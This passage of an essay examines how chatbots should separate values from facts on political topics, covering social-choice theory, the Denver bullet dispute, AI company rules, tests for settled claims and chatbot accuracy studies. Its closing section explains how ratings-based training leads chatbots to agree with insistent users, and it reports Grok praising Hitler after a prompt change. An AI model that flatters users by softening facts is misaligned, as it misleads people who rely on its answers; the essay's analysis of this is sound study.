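| Alice | 0.20 | 10 and 3 | 1 and 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.70 | 2 and 9 | 9 and 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.45 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Both prefer *y*, but the official who averages their views chooses *x*. A different average would not solve the general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, set four conditions for a group's decisions. The group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The group must hold any belief that all its members share, and it must never choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the only rules that meet all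 four conditions take the group's beliefs from one member, called a dictator, and ignore everyone else's. Brandl (2020) summarises a later theorem by Mongin, which implies that society's preferences must coincide with one person's unless everyone has the same beliefs or everyone has the same values.

The duel shows why compromise fails. Let society give weight *w* to the first man's values and 1 − *w* to the second's, and let *q* be the probability it gives to the first man winning. The duel is then worth

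12 × (*w* − ½) × (*q* − ½) − 2.

If society treats the men's values equally, *w* is ½ and the duel is worth −2, whatever society believes about who will win. To approve the duel as both men do, society has to strongly favour the same man both in its beliefs about who will win and in the weight it gives to each man's values. Even if it fully adopts the first man's belief that he is 85 per cent likely to win, it must give his values more than 97.6 per cent of the weight. If the men were only just confident enough to fight, the required weight would be even closer to 100 per cent. The rule also requires society to set the weights on values independently of beliefs, so it can't make an exception for duellists.

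Most theorists respond by giving up the general Pareto principle, which requires society to honour every preference that all its members share. Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only to choices between options whose chances everyone agrees on. Society's beliefs can then be a weighted combination of its members' beliefs, and its values a weighted combination of their values, without a dictator.

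The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a gentler restriction, which Metschl calls robust unanimity. Each person keeps their own values but reconsiders the options using every other person's beliefs in turn. Society respects a shared preference only if everyone still holds it under each set of beliefs. Neither duellist would fight if he accepted the other's estimate of who will win. This is close to asking Dan and Eva whether they would still want the patrols at 50 crimes, except that the 50 comes from evidence and not from another person. Only Eva would still want them.

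An official can also go too far by dismissing people's beliefs as noise, because even mistaken beliefs can carry information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, and neither sees the other's. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who draws a white ball will say this because the other ball is probably black, while someone who draws a black ball will expect a total of zero, which is even. Both people reasoned sensibly and were wrong, but an observer who hears both say "odd" can infer that both drew white and that the total is two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa and colleagues' restricted principle, which can require society to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

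A user's figure of 500 prevented crimes may likewise contain information, if it comes from a district where patrols achieved something like that.

A company that trains a chatbot for equal approval across groups has to combine people's preferences, even though the chatbot doesn't need to when it answers one person at a time. If supporters of the police approve of a reply about body cameras because they take it to mean that officers will be cleared, and critics approve because they take it to mean the opposite, the high approval scores are spurious in Mongin's sense.

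### One ballot, two questions

People may also support something because they are answering different questions. Jonathan Wolff (1994), in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem*, considered elections in which some people vote for what is good for them and others for what they think is good for everyone. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells his example. Option A would benefit 40 per cent of voters and option B the other 60 per cent. Only 20 per cent of people, spread evenly across both groups, think that A serves the common good. If the first group votes from self-interest and the second for the common good, A receives

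40% + (20% × 60%) = 52%

and wins. It is in the interest of only a minority, and 80 per cent of people think it is worse for the country. The result can't tell anyone what the majority needs or what it considers right, because the voters weren't all asked the same thing, or didn't all hear it that way.

Wolff's numbers describe an unlikely case, as Futility Closet points out, and real voters often have both motives at once. It is also unclear how much this matters for democracy. Christiano (1995), in *Voting and Democracy*, separates what voters aim at from what they ought to aim at. Someone who thinks voters may properly pursue their own interests will be less troubled by A's victory than someone who thinks they should vote for the common good.

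The example gives a chatbot a third thing to find out, which is whose benefit the person has in mind. A shopkeeper who has had two burglaries and writes that "we need patrols" may mean that they would help her street, or that they would be the best use of the city's money. A chatbot needs figures for her street to answer the first claim well and figures for the whole city to answer the second. "Value per crime" in Dan's and Eva's sums is ambiguous in the same way, because it does not specify whose crimes they are counting.

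### Bullets in Denver

Denver once had some success separating what people wanted from what they believed, in a dispute over police bullets. In 1974 the city's police wanted to replace their ordinary bullets with hollow-point ones, which expand on impact. They argued that the new bullets would stop an attacker more reliably and be less likely to pass through him and hit someone else. Civil liberties groups and others objected that the bullets caused needlessly terrible wounds. Opponents' demands led to proposed legislation, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). Each side found ballistics experts to support it.

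The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, thought that the city was asking its experts the wrong question. An expert who says which bullet the police should carry has to combine technical knowledge with a view of how much a suspect's survival matters, and has no special authority on the second. Hammond and Adelman therefore split the work:

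1. They identified three things that people in the dispute cared about, namely stopping effectiveness, severity of injury and threat to bystanders.
2. A panel of ballistics and medical experts rated about 80 real bullets on each of the three, without considering which bullet was best.
3. Citizens, city councillors and other officials judged how acceptable various imaginary bullets would be, given their scores on the three qualities. Hammond and Adelman calculated from these judgements how much weight each person gave to each quality.
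4. They combined the experts' ratings with a set of weights to give every bullet a total score.

The method for calculating weights in the third step came from Hammond's earlier work on clinical judgement. He used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how far each piece of information influenced people's answers. This has an advantage over a questionnaire because people often can't explain their own priorities accurately. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how he tested the method on ten clinicians who estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests. Regression models fitted to the clinicians' judgements of 39 patients predicted their judgements of another 39 well, with a median correlation of 0.85.

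In Denver, people weighted the three qualities very differently, and the final calculation weighted all three equally. A hollow-point bullet that combined high stopping effectiveness with relatively low injury scored best. The experts' ratings showed that stopping effectiveness and injury were only loosely related, although both sides had tended to assume that a more effective bullet must also cause worse injuries. The council accepted the bullet and the police adopted it.

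Part of this success was luck. If stopping effectiveness and injury had always risen together, the ratings would have made the conflict clearer without resolving it, and equal weights would have looked like an arbitrary compromise. The parties' agreement on a bullet also doesn't show that it worked better on the street. And bullets are unusually easy to compare. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal project of the period, could compare them by their potential to incapacitate people, but no similar laboratory test exists for the effect of immigration on a town.

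Hammond and Adelman's definitions also contained value judgements. Severity of injury was defined as the chance that a man shot in the torso would die within two weeks. By that measure, a bullet that leaves its victim paralysed for life counts as no more severe than one that leaves a small scar. The experts' ratings were factual once everyone had accepted the measure, but choosing the measure was a decision about which injuries mattered.

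### Words and standards of proof

Many words in political arguments describe something and judge it at the same time. Calling an act "violent" or "fraud" usually condemns it. Philosophers call such words thick concepts, and some philosophers, including Hilary Putnam, doubt that the description can be cleanly separated from the judgement. People who don't share the judgement may not be able to predict which new cases others will apply the word to.

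Official definitions of violence also differ. The FBI counts murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault as violent crime, but leaves out simple assault. In England and Wales, the category of violence against the person also includes stalking and harassment, some of which involves no physical contact. A left-wing activist may call an eviction violent, and a right-wing activist may call a late change to postal voting rules election fraud even if every ballot came from a real voter. Both may understand what happened correctly, but disagree with their opponents at least partly about what should be called violence or fraud.

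A chatbot can often avoid the problem by replacing the word with something that people can count. "How many people went to hospital with stab wounds?" and "How many ballots were cast in the names of dead people?" have the same answers for everyone. This leaves out the activist's claim that the eviction was wrong, which no hospital figure bears on. But the chatbot only needs neutral wording for the part that evidence can test. It can then discuss whether the eviction was wrong as a question of values.

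Opponents may refuse to restate their claims in testable terms, though. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) considered how a referee might get opposing experts to state their factual claims in a form others could test. He worried that hostile parties would offer statements too "loaded" to test, and he tried to organise such an exchange between experts who disagreed about high-voltage power lines. A chatbot has even less power than a referee to make anyone accept a definition, but it can state which one it is using.

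The other main objection concerns how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If Rudner is right, values help determine what counts as a scientific fact.

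Suppose two people agree that the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that night patrols reduce crime. One thinks that adopting a useless scheme would be four times as bad as missing a useful one, so they should want 80 per cent certainty and will say that the patrols are unproven. The other has the opposite priorities, needs only 20 per cent certainty, and will say that the patrols work.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can leave such decisions to others by reporting only the 70 per cent probability. Rudner had already objected that settling on that probability also means accepting a hypothesis, this time about the strength of the evidence. He was right, but a chatbot that gives the figure leaves the user much more to decide than one that says patrols do or don't work.

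Heather Douglas gives a stronger answer to Jeffrey, arguing that values affect research long before anyone calculates a probability. Her 2000 paper discusses rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. When a slide is hard to read, a pathologist who calls it cancer risks overregulation, and one who calls it harmless risks letting people fall ill. A probability calculated from the counts reflects those choices without showing them. Police officers make a similar choice when they decide whether to record a shove outside a pub as an assault.

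Values can play a part in science without making facts a matter of values. In the lectures in *The Rightful Place of Science*, Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist requires but not to take the place of evidence. A pathologist may classify doubtful slides as cancer to be safe, but may not classify a healthy liver as cancerous because she dislikes the chemical industry. In *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), Douglas adds that the values scientists use in analyses for public policy should reflect the public's, and that citizens should have a way to influence them. Denver's citizens had this kind of influence over the weights.

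### A reply to the crime message

Separating what a person wants from what they believe works best when people can agree on something to count, independent evidence exists, and the user is willing to say what evidence would be enough. The separation is never complete, because someone has to choose what to count and how to treat doubtful cases. A chatbot can't avoid those choices, but it can tell the user which ones were made.

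Suppose the user who wrote that crime is at a record high, and who did not want "the official line", adds that this is why the city must pay for night patrols. With invented figures, a chatbot might reply:

> Last year's murder rate was not a record. It was 6 per 100,000 people, compared with 9 in 1993. If you don't trust police figures, death certificates, which doctors complete, give almost the same numbers. Assaults are harder to judge, because many victims never report them. The best studies suggest that night patrols would prevent about 50 crimes a year here, probably between 30 and 80. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how much preventing each crime matters to you compared with what else the city could do with the money. Would 50 be enough, or were you expecting a lot more?

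The reply corrects the factual claim in a way the user can check and makes clear where the evidence is weak. It still relies on value judgements in choosing murder as the main measure and in deciding which studies are "best". A user who cares mostly about burglary could fairly object to the choice of murder. If the user had not mentioned patrols, the reply should have stopped after the sentence on assaults.

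The closing question distinguishes Dan from Eva, and the range of 30 to 80 is narrow enough to settle the matter for both, since Dan needs at least 100 and Eva only 20. Few people have already decided how much preventing a crime is worth to them, so a user may have to make up an answer on the spot or may ignore the question. But if Eva replies that 50 is plenty, the chatbot can use that figure to help her write to the council in favour of the patrols.

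## Which disputed facts an AI may state as settled

In the invented reply about crime, the chatbot stated flatly that last year's murder rate was not a record, but was more careful about assaults. Somebody has to decide which facts a chatbot may state flatly. The companies that build chatbots have published rules for political topics, and the US government has written some for the systems it buys, but none lists the facts that count as settled. Much therefore depends on how people and models interpret a few words such as "reliable" and "consensus".

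### What the written rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The newest edition, which OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, removed most of the advice on style but kept the rule that models should answer questions objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one only from its guess about what they want to hear.

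*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", and that anyone who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it openly. Under this rule, a user who keeps insisting that crime is at a record high doesn't change the answer. A request not to hear "the official line" is harder to classify. The user may want the chatbot to say that crime is at a record high, or only to leave out the police statistics, which it can do honestly.

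The objectivity rule gives less guidance on how a model should recognise a fact. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier edition that called for "factual accuracy and reliability" and a fair account of significant viewpoints from reliable sources. That leaves the model, and so whoever trained it, to judge which sources are reliable. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text, but they approve general rules rather than particular findings, such as one about crime.

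OpenAI compares its approach to a constitution supplemented by case law, in which explicit rulings deal with messy cases. Worked examples in the Model Spec could serve as such rulings for disputed facts. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the October edition with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. For instance, an example about whether the earth is flat would give a model little help in deciding how to present the results of a crime survey.

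Anthropic is more explicit about when balance is appropriate. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), it asks its model Claude to be accurate on politically sensitive topics and to try to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". Claude therefore doesn't have to give the other side equal room where the evidence has produced a consensus. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when an official scientific or government body takes a different position. It considers deliberately vague answers dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy. A business that builds a product on Claude may switch off balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice, but may not have Claude deceive users with false information.

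As with Rawls's exception for controversial science, it isn't clear whose agreement counts. Since Claude may contradict official bodies, Anthropic presumably doesn't mean a consensus of governments. Claude may also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, but it must judge for itself whether its reasons are good. A commentary published by the Oversight Board, *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objects that Anthropic provides no procedure for resolving conflicts between its aims. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, so it has a professional interest in such procedures, but it is right that one is missing. A user who thinks Claude has wrongly called a claim settled can complain, but has no independent body to appeal to.

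Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the system prompts of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions Grok receives before a conversation. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to look for sources from all sides, assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". xAI removed the sentence about political incorrectness within days, after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. It later added an instruction to base answers on Grok's independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

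This formally gives the model's own research more authority than any outside body, but people at xAI have interfered with it. In February 2025 an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May someone altered the prompt so that Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that neither change had been authorised. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk replied publicly that this was "objectively false" and that he was working on it. The comparison depends on which attacks count as political, so Grok should state the definition it uses, but that dependence does not justify the owner announcing the answer.

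The US government's rules cover only the language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, was meant to stop agencies from buying systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Under the first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

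Read literally, the order requires a model to state a politically disputed fact if the evidence supports it, whichever party dislikes it. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into contracts, obtain documents about the model from the seller, and make sure users can report answers that break the rules. Neither the order nor this guidance defines what makes information reliable, so in a dispute the agency that bought the system decides first. The order also allows an agency to charge a seller the cost of removing a system that breaks the rules. A seller could therefore lose money by contradicting what the current administration believes, even if the order doesn't require it to agree.

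### A test for what is settled

An AI can judge whether a disputed claim is settled by asking how precise it is, how good the evidence is, whether the sources are independent and how far specialists agree. These questions are a better guide than anyone's authority.

The first step is to make the claim precise, because a vague claim can't be settled, though some of its more precise versions can be. For example, "Elections are corrupt" is too vague to settle, but it is settled that Joe Biden received more votes than Donald Trump in Georgia in 2020. In many political arguments, the claim is vague and each side defends the version that suits it.

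The quality of the evidence depends on the claim. A count of death certificates is good evidence of how many people were murdered, but it can't show whether a new law reduced the number. For that, researchers need to estimate how many murders there would have been without the law, usually by comparing similar places that did and didn't pass it.

Independence matters because reports that share a source can repeat its mistakes. If the three reports that convinced Ann, the unbiased reader, had all copied one police spreadsheet, the second and third should not have made her any surer. A chatbot that finds the same figure on ten websites may likewise have only one source for it.

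Agreement among specialists is useful when a chatbot can't check the evidence itself, but specialists may also share political views. A conservative can reasonably point out that few American social scientists are conservatives. One remedy is to give extra weight to findings by people who wanted, or at least expected, a different answer, because their conclusions are less likely to come from political loyalty.

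The test measures how settled a claim is. If a claim does well on every part of the test, the chatbot should state it plainly. If two good sources disagree because they measure different things, the chatbot should say which measure gives which answer. If good studies of the same thing disagree, it should give the range of results and leave the question open.

### Warming and the 2020 election

The claim that humans have warmed the planet is strong on every criterion. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, estimated that the planet's surface had warmed by 1.06°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and that human activity had caused 1.07°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The human contribution can exceed the total because natural influences may have slightly cooled the planet.

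The evidence for human-caused warming includes thermometers on land, measurements of ocean heat and satellite observations. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, as expected from extra carbon dioxide, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. The physicist Richard Muller distrusted the existing temperature records and set up a project to check them, partly funded by a foundation of the conservative industrialist Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the records had been right and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

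Other climate claims are less certain. The IPCC estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, a range wide enough to matter for policy. It also has low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of tropical cyclones, although it thinks a larger share of them have been intense in recent decades. So a chatbot should correct both a user who says warming is a hoax and one who says scientists have proved that hurricanes are becoming more frequent everywhere.

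The result of the 2020 US presidential election is settled too. Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232. Trump and his allies lost almost all of more than 60 lawsuits, some of them before judges he had appointed. Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand and confirmed Biden's victory there. Republicans in the Arizona Senate hired a company whose head had promoted claims of fraud to review the count in the state's largest county. The company found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than the official count.

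A chatbot should still be careful about which claims it calls settled. The Associated Press found fewer than 475 potential cases of fraud in six disputed states, where Biden's combined margin was about 311,000 votes. "There was no fraud" is therefore probably false, but "fraud did not change the result" is as well established as facts about elections can be. Calling the election rigged because social media companies limited the spread of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop is a different claim. It concerns influence on voters and is partly a value judgement about fairness, so a recount can't settle it.

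Many Democrats have made a similar mistake about the 2016 election. Russian agents did steal and release emails and spread propaganda, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that they had changed any votes. In a 2018 YouGov poll, about two-thirds of Democrats still thought it was definitely or probably true that Russia had tampered with the vote tallies.

### Whether crime is up

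Even a precise version of "crime is up" can be true according to one source and false according to another. The United States has two main national sources of crime data. The FBI adds up crimes that police forces record, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of people whether anyone has committed a crime against them. The survey includes crimes that victims never reported to the police, which make up more than half of violent crimes in some years. But it doesn't cover murders, or crimes against children under 12 or people without a home. It also counts simple assaults as violent crime, whereas the FBI doesn't.

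These are the changes from the year before, with the FBI's figures as it first published them:

| Year | Violent crime (FBI) | Murder (FBI) | Rate of violent crime (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −1.7% | −6.1% | +42% |
| 2023 | −3.0% | −11.6% | −4% |
| 2024 | −4.5% | −14.9% | +4% |

The survey's changes for 2023 and 2024 are small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in 2022 is not. In late 2023, people could cite one government source to claim that violent crime had jumped and another to claim that it had fallen. The economist John Lott later noticed that the FBI had revised its figures to show violent crime rising by about 4.5 per cent in 2022 instead of falling. Users therefore have some reason to distrust "the official line" on crime, and a chatbot that quotes only the FBI's first figure for 2022 misinforms people.

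Neither source supports the claim that crime is at a record high. The murder rate was about 5 per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 10.2 in 1980. The survey found about 23 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2024, down from about 80 in 1993. Murder has continued to fall. The Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, counted 21 per cent fewer homicides in 2025 than in 2024 across 35 American cities. So "crime is at a record high" is false for the country, but the survey supports the claim that "violent crime rose after 2021". National figures can't settle the claim that "crime has risen on my street".

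Britain had the opposite pattern. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them, and the statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from the police figures. Forces then began to record more of the violence they already knew about. Recorded violence rose steeply over the next few years, while the national survey of victims showed no comparable rise. A chatbot that relied on police records would have wrongly told people that violence was rising sharply.

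Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the reply that suits them best as a group. If the message says that crime is up, some senders will have seen a news report about murder and others will have had their car broken into. A short reply can say that murder has fallen a lot, that the two national sources conflict on other violence since 2021, and that local figures may differ. This reply is less satisfying than "that's false", but it would mislead few of the senders.

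### Nuclear power and police killings

The claim that nuclear power is the deadliest energy source clearly fails the test. Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, estimates that nuclear power has caused 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal has caused 24.6, mostly through air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 Americans use in a year.

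The weak point is Chernobyl, because nobody can identify which later cancers its radiation caused. Our World in Data counts only a few hundred deaths from the accident. A 2006 report for the Green group in the European Parliament, which opposes nuclear power, put future cancer deaths at between 30,000 and 60,000. The world's reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours altogether, so accepting even the highest number gives

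60,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour,

about a fortieth of the figure for coal. No plausible estimate for Chernobyl rescues the claim. But the choice does affect another claim, popular with supporters of nuclear power, that it is as safe as wind and solar. Our World in Data puts those at 0.04 and 0.02, so nuclear power matches them on its own estimate but not on the Greens'. A chatbot can call the comparison with coal settled, and should say that the comparison with wind depends on how one counts the victims of Chernobyl.

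Many people on the left also greatly overestimate how many unarmed people the American police kill. In a survey by the Skeptic Research Center, more than half of those who called themselves "very liberal" thought that police had killed at least 1,000 unarmed Black men in 2019. The databases the Center consulted put the number between 13 and 27. One database counts only shootings, while the other includes deaths by other means. The count also depends on the definition of "unarmed", which may or may not include a man who tries to drive his car at an officer. No reasonable definition brings the total near 1,000, which is roughly how many people of all races the police shoot dead in a year, most of them armed.

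The correction is easy to misuse, because a chatbot that gave only the lower total could leave users thinking there was no racial disparity to explain. Relative to population, Black Americans are more than twice as likely as white Americans to die in a police shooting. Giving only that ratio could make users think the total was very large. The ratio also doesn't show on its own how much discrimination contributes to the disparity, because researchers disagree about what to compare the deaths with, such as the population or the number of people the police stop.

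Activists were right to distrust the official count of police killings, and independent databases were better than the government's. A 2021 study in *The Lancet* compared official death records with databases compiled by journalists and campaigners, and estimated that the official records had missed or misclassified more than half of deaths from police violence between 1980 and 2018. A chatbot that always followed official statistics would have given the wrong answer for decades.

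### Gun laws and minimum wages

Claims about what a policy achieves are usually harder to settle than claims about what has happened. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has reviewed studies of gun laws since 2018 and grades the evidence for each effect separately. It gives its highest grade to the findings that laws requiring owners to store guns away from children reduce suicides and accidental shootings among young people, and that "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force without first trying to retreat, increase gun homicides. But it finds the evidence inconclusive on whether assault weapon bans reduce mass shootings. Mass shootings are rare enough that a few incidents can change the result.

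"Gun laws work" and "gun laws don't work" are therefore both too vague. A chatbot should be more confident about the effects of safe-storage laws than about those of assault weapons bans, even though the same people tend to support both. If the studies of a ban are inconclusive, the ban may be useful or useless, and supporters and opponents of gun control both tend to forget this.

The effect of minimum wages on jobs is open for a different reason. There are many good studies, but they disagree. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues looked at 138 minimum wage increases in American states and found that the number of low-paid jobs stayed about the same over the following five years. David Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed American studies and found that 79 per cent of the main estimates showed job losses. In 2019 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum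 to $15 an hour by 2025 would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, but gave a plausible range of about zero to 3.7 million.

The size of the increase matters too. Few economists expect a 50-cent rise in the minimum wage to destroy many jobs, or a $50 minimum to destroy none. A chatbot can therefore reject both "raising the minimum wage never costs jobs" and "raising it always costs jobs" as too sweeping. For a moderate rise, it should present both sides and say roughly how far apart they are, which is not false balance because economists do disagree.

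### When the official source is disputed

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report on climate change by five researchers whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen, all known for thinking that mainstream science exaggerates the danger. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many climate models overestimate warming, that it would do less economic damage than many people believe, and that most types of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw the legal basis for many US emissions limits, its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

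More than 85 climate scientists published a response of over 400 pages that September. They said the report relied on selected evidence, misrepresented studies and contained errors that outside reviewers would have caught. The National Academies of Sciences, which Congress chartered to advise the government, published its own assessment the same month. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

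A chatbot that trusts official sources gets no clear answer when the Energy Department and the National Academies disagree, because both are official in some sense. Counting signatures is a poor substitute, since a large group can also be wrong. The test works better if the chatbot applies it to one claim at a time. The five people who wrote the Energy Department's report don't dispute that humans are warming the planet, so their report gives no reason to treat that as open. Their doubts about climate models are partly mainstream. Climate scientists had already pointed out that some recent models warm too fast, and the IPCC adjusted its projections accordingly. The size of the future economic damage is uncertain too, and economists' estimates vary widely. But one official selected all five writers, and their report had no outside peer review before publication, so it adds little independent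 support on any of these points.

If a user cites the report, an AI answering fairly would say who wrote it and which of its claims other scientists accept or reject. It would not call the authors frauds, or describe the field as evenly split just because a government department published their work.

Official websites can also change suddenly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had long stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism, but in November 2025 it changed the page to say that this claim was not evidence-based. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had argued for years that vaccines might be responsible. No new study had overturned the earlier research, which includes a Danish study of more than 650,000 children that found no increase in autism among those given the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A chatbot that took its answer from the CDC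 would have changed that answer because of Kennedy's appointment.

Anthropic's instruction to follow the evidence even against official bodies works well in this case. It would work badly if Claude wrongly thought it had found an error that specialists had missed. The instruction is safest where other specialists and institutions also reject the official position, as they do on vaccines, and most dangerous where the model has only its own argument. Under the federal rules, an agency might also object to a model that contradicts the agency's own report. The truth-seeking principle would support the model, but the agency would be judging a dispute over its own work.

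### How often chatbots get political facts wrong

Even good rules help little if models get the facts wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Independent tests suggest accuracy is a serious problem, though they measure different things and most published ones used models that have since been replaced.

In a 2025 study, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models did poorly from memory. More time to reason made little difference, and web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the models' average score more than tripled. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble finding the right evidence than reasoning about it.

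This test is harsh because PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and a model is marked wrong for calling a claim false when PolitiFact rated it "Pants on Fire", though that answer misleads nobody. The test is also easy in one respect, since giving a model PolitiFact's own summary nearly gives it the answer. The results therefore show how a model performs after a person has checked the claim, and not how it would handle a rumour that began an hour ago. The scoring also treats PolitiFact's verdicts as correct, and conservatives have long accused PolitiFact of judging Republicans more strictly.

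NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests how often leading chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated the claim in 18 per cent of cases, rejected it in 51 per cent and gave no answer in 31 per cent. A year later they repeated it in 35 per cent of cases, rejected it in 65 per cent and always answered. Part of the increase came from the chatbots no longer declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the share that repeated the claim rose less, from 26 per cent (18 ÷ 69) to 35 per cent. NewsGuard's prompts include leading questions and deliberate attempts to elicit misinformation, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer errors. The company also sells AI developers data for avoiding such errors, so it has an interest in the result.

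Public broadcasters in 18 countries ran a larger test in 2025, in which journalists judged about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 per cent. Many of the questions had little to do with party politics, and the broadcasters compete with chatbots for their audience. But the outdated answers point to a particular danger for political facts, since officeholders, laws and vote counts change after a model's training ends.

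People seem to ask chatbots for facts that could affect their vote more often than they ask how to vote. Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), it reports that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting. Only about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. Questions about where candidates stood on an issue were more common. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure whether the answers were right.

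Elections also show that a fact can become settled within a week. In 2020 the Associated Press declared Biden the winner four days after election day, once states had counted enough postal votes. A chatbot that named a winner on election night would have been guessing, even if it was right. By mid-December, after the states had certified their results and the electors had voted, a chatbot that still called the outcome disputed would have been wrong about the election, even though the political dispute continued.

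## How AI answers change with the user's politics and persistence

A chatbot may state a fact plainly to a user who has expressed no opinion about it, but hedge the same fact for someone who has just spent ten minutes calling it a scam. A test with neutrally worded questions would not reveal this difference, and neither user would notice it because each sees only one conversation.

This kind of sycophancy is a particular danger with politically charged claims, because people who insist on such a claim usually make clear which side they are on before they ask anything.

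### How ratings teach a model to agree

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At this stage it might continue "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, as a quiz would. Developers then train it on examples of questions with good answers to teach it to reply. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

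The trouble starts with the rankings. As Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, explains, the people who rank answers tend to prefer agreeable ones, and the model generalises from their choices. A simplified calculation shows what can follow. Suppose an answer earns *a* points for being correct and *b* points for agreeing with the user, and the chatbot puts the probability that the user is wrong at *p*. Contradicting the user earns *a* × *p* on average, and agreeing earns *a* × (1 − *p*) + *b*. Contradiction pays only when

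*p* > ½ × (1 + *b*/*a*).

If training rewards a chatbot 40 per cent as much for agreeing with the user as for being right, the chatbot has to be more than 70 per cent sure that the user is wrong before it will contradict them. A chatbot that is 99 per cent sure that humans are warming the planet would still contradict a sceptic, while one that is 60 per cent sure about last year's burglary figures would give way. Real training is much messier, but the calculation suggests that problems are more likely on questions where the chatbot is less sure.

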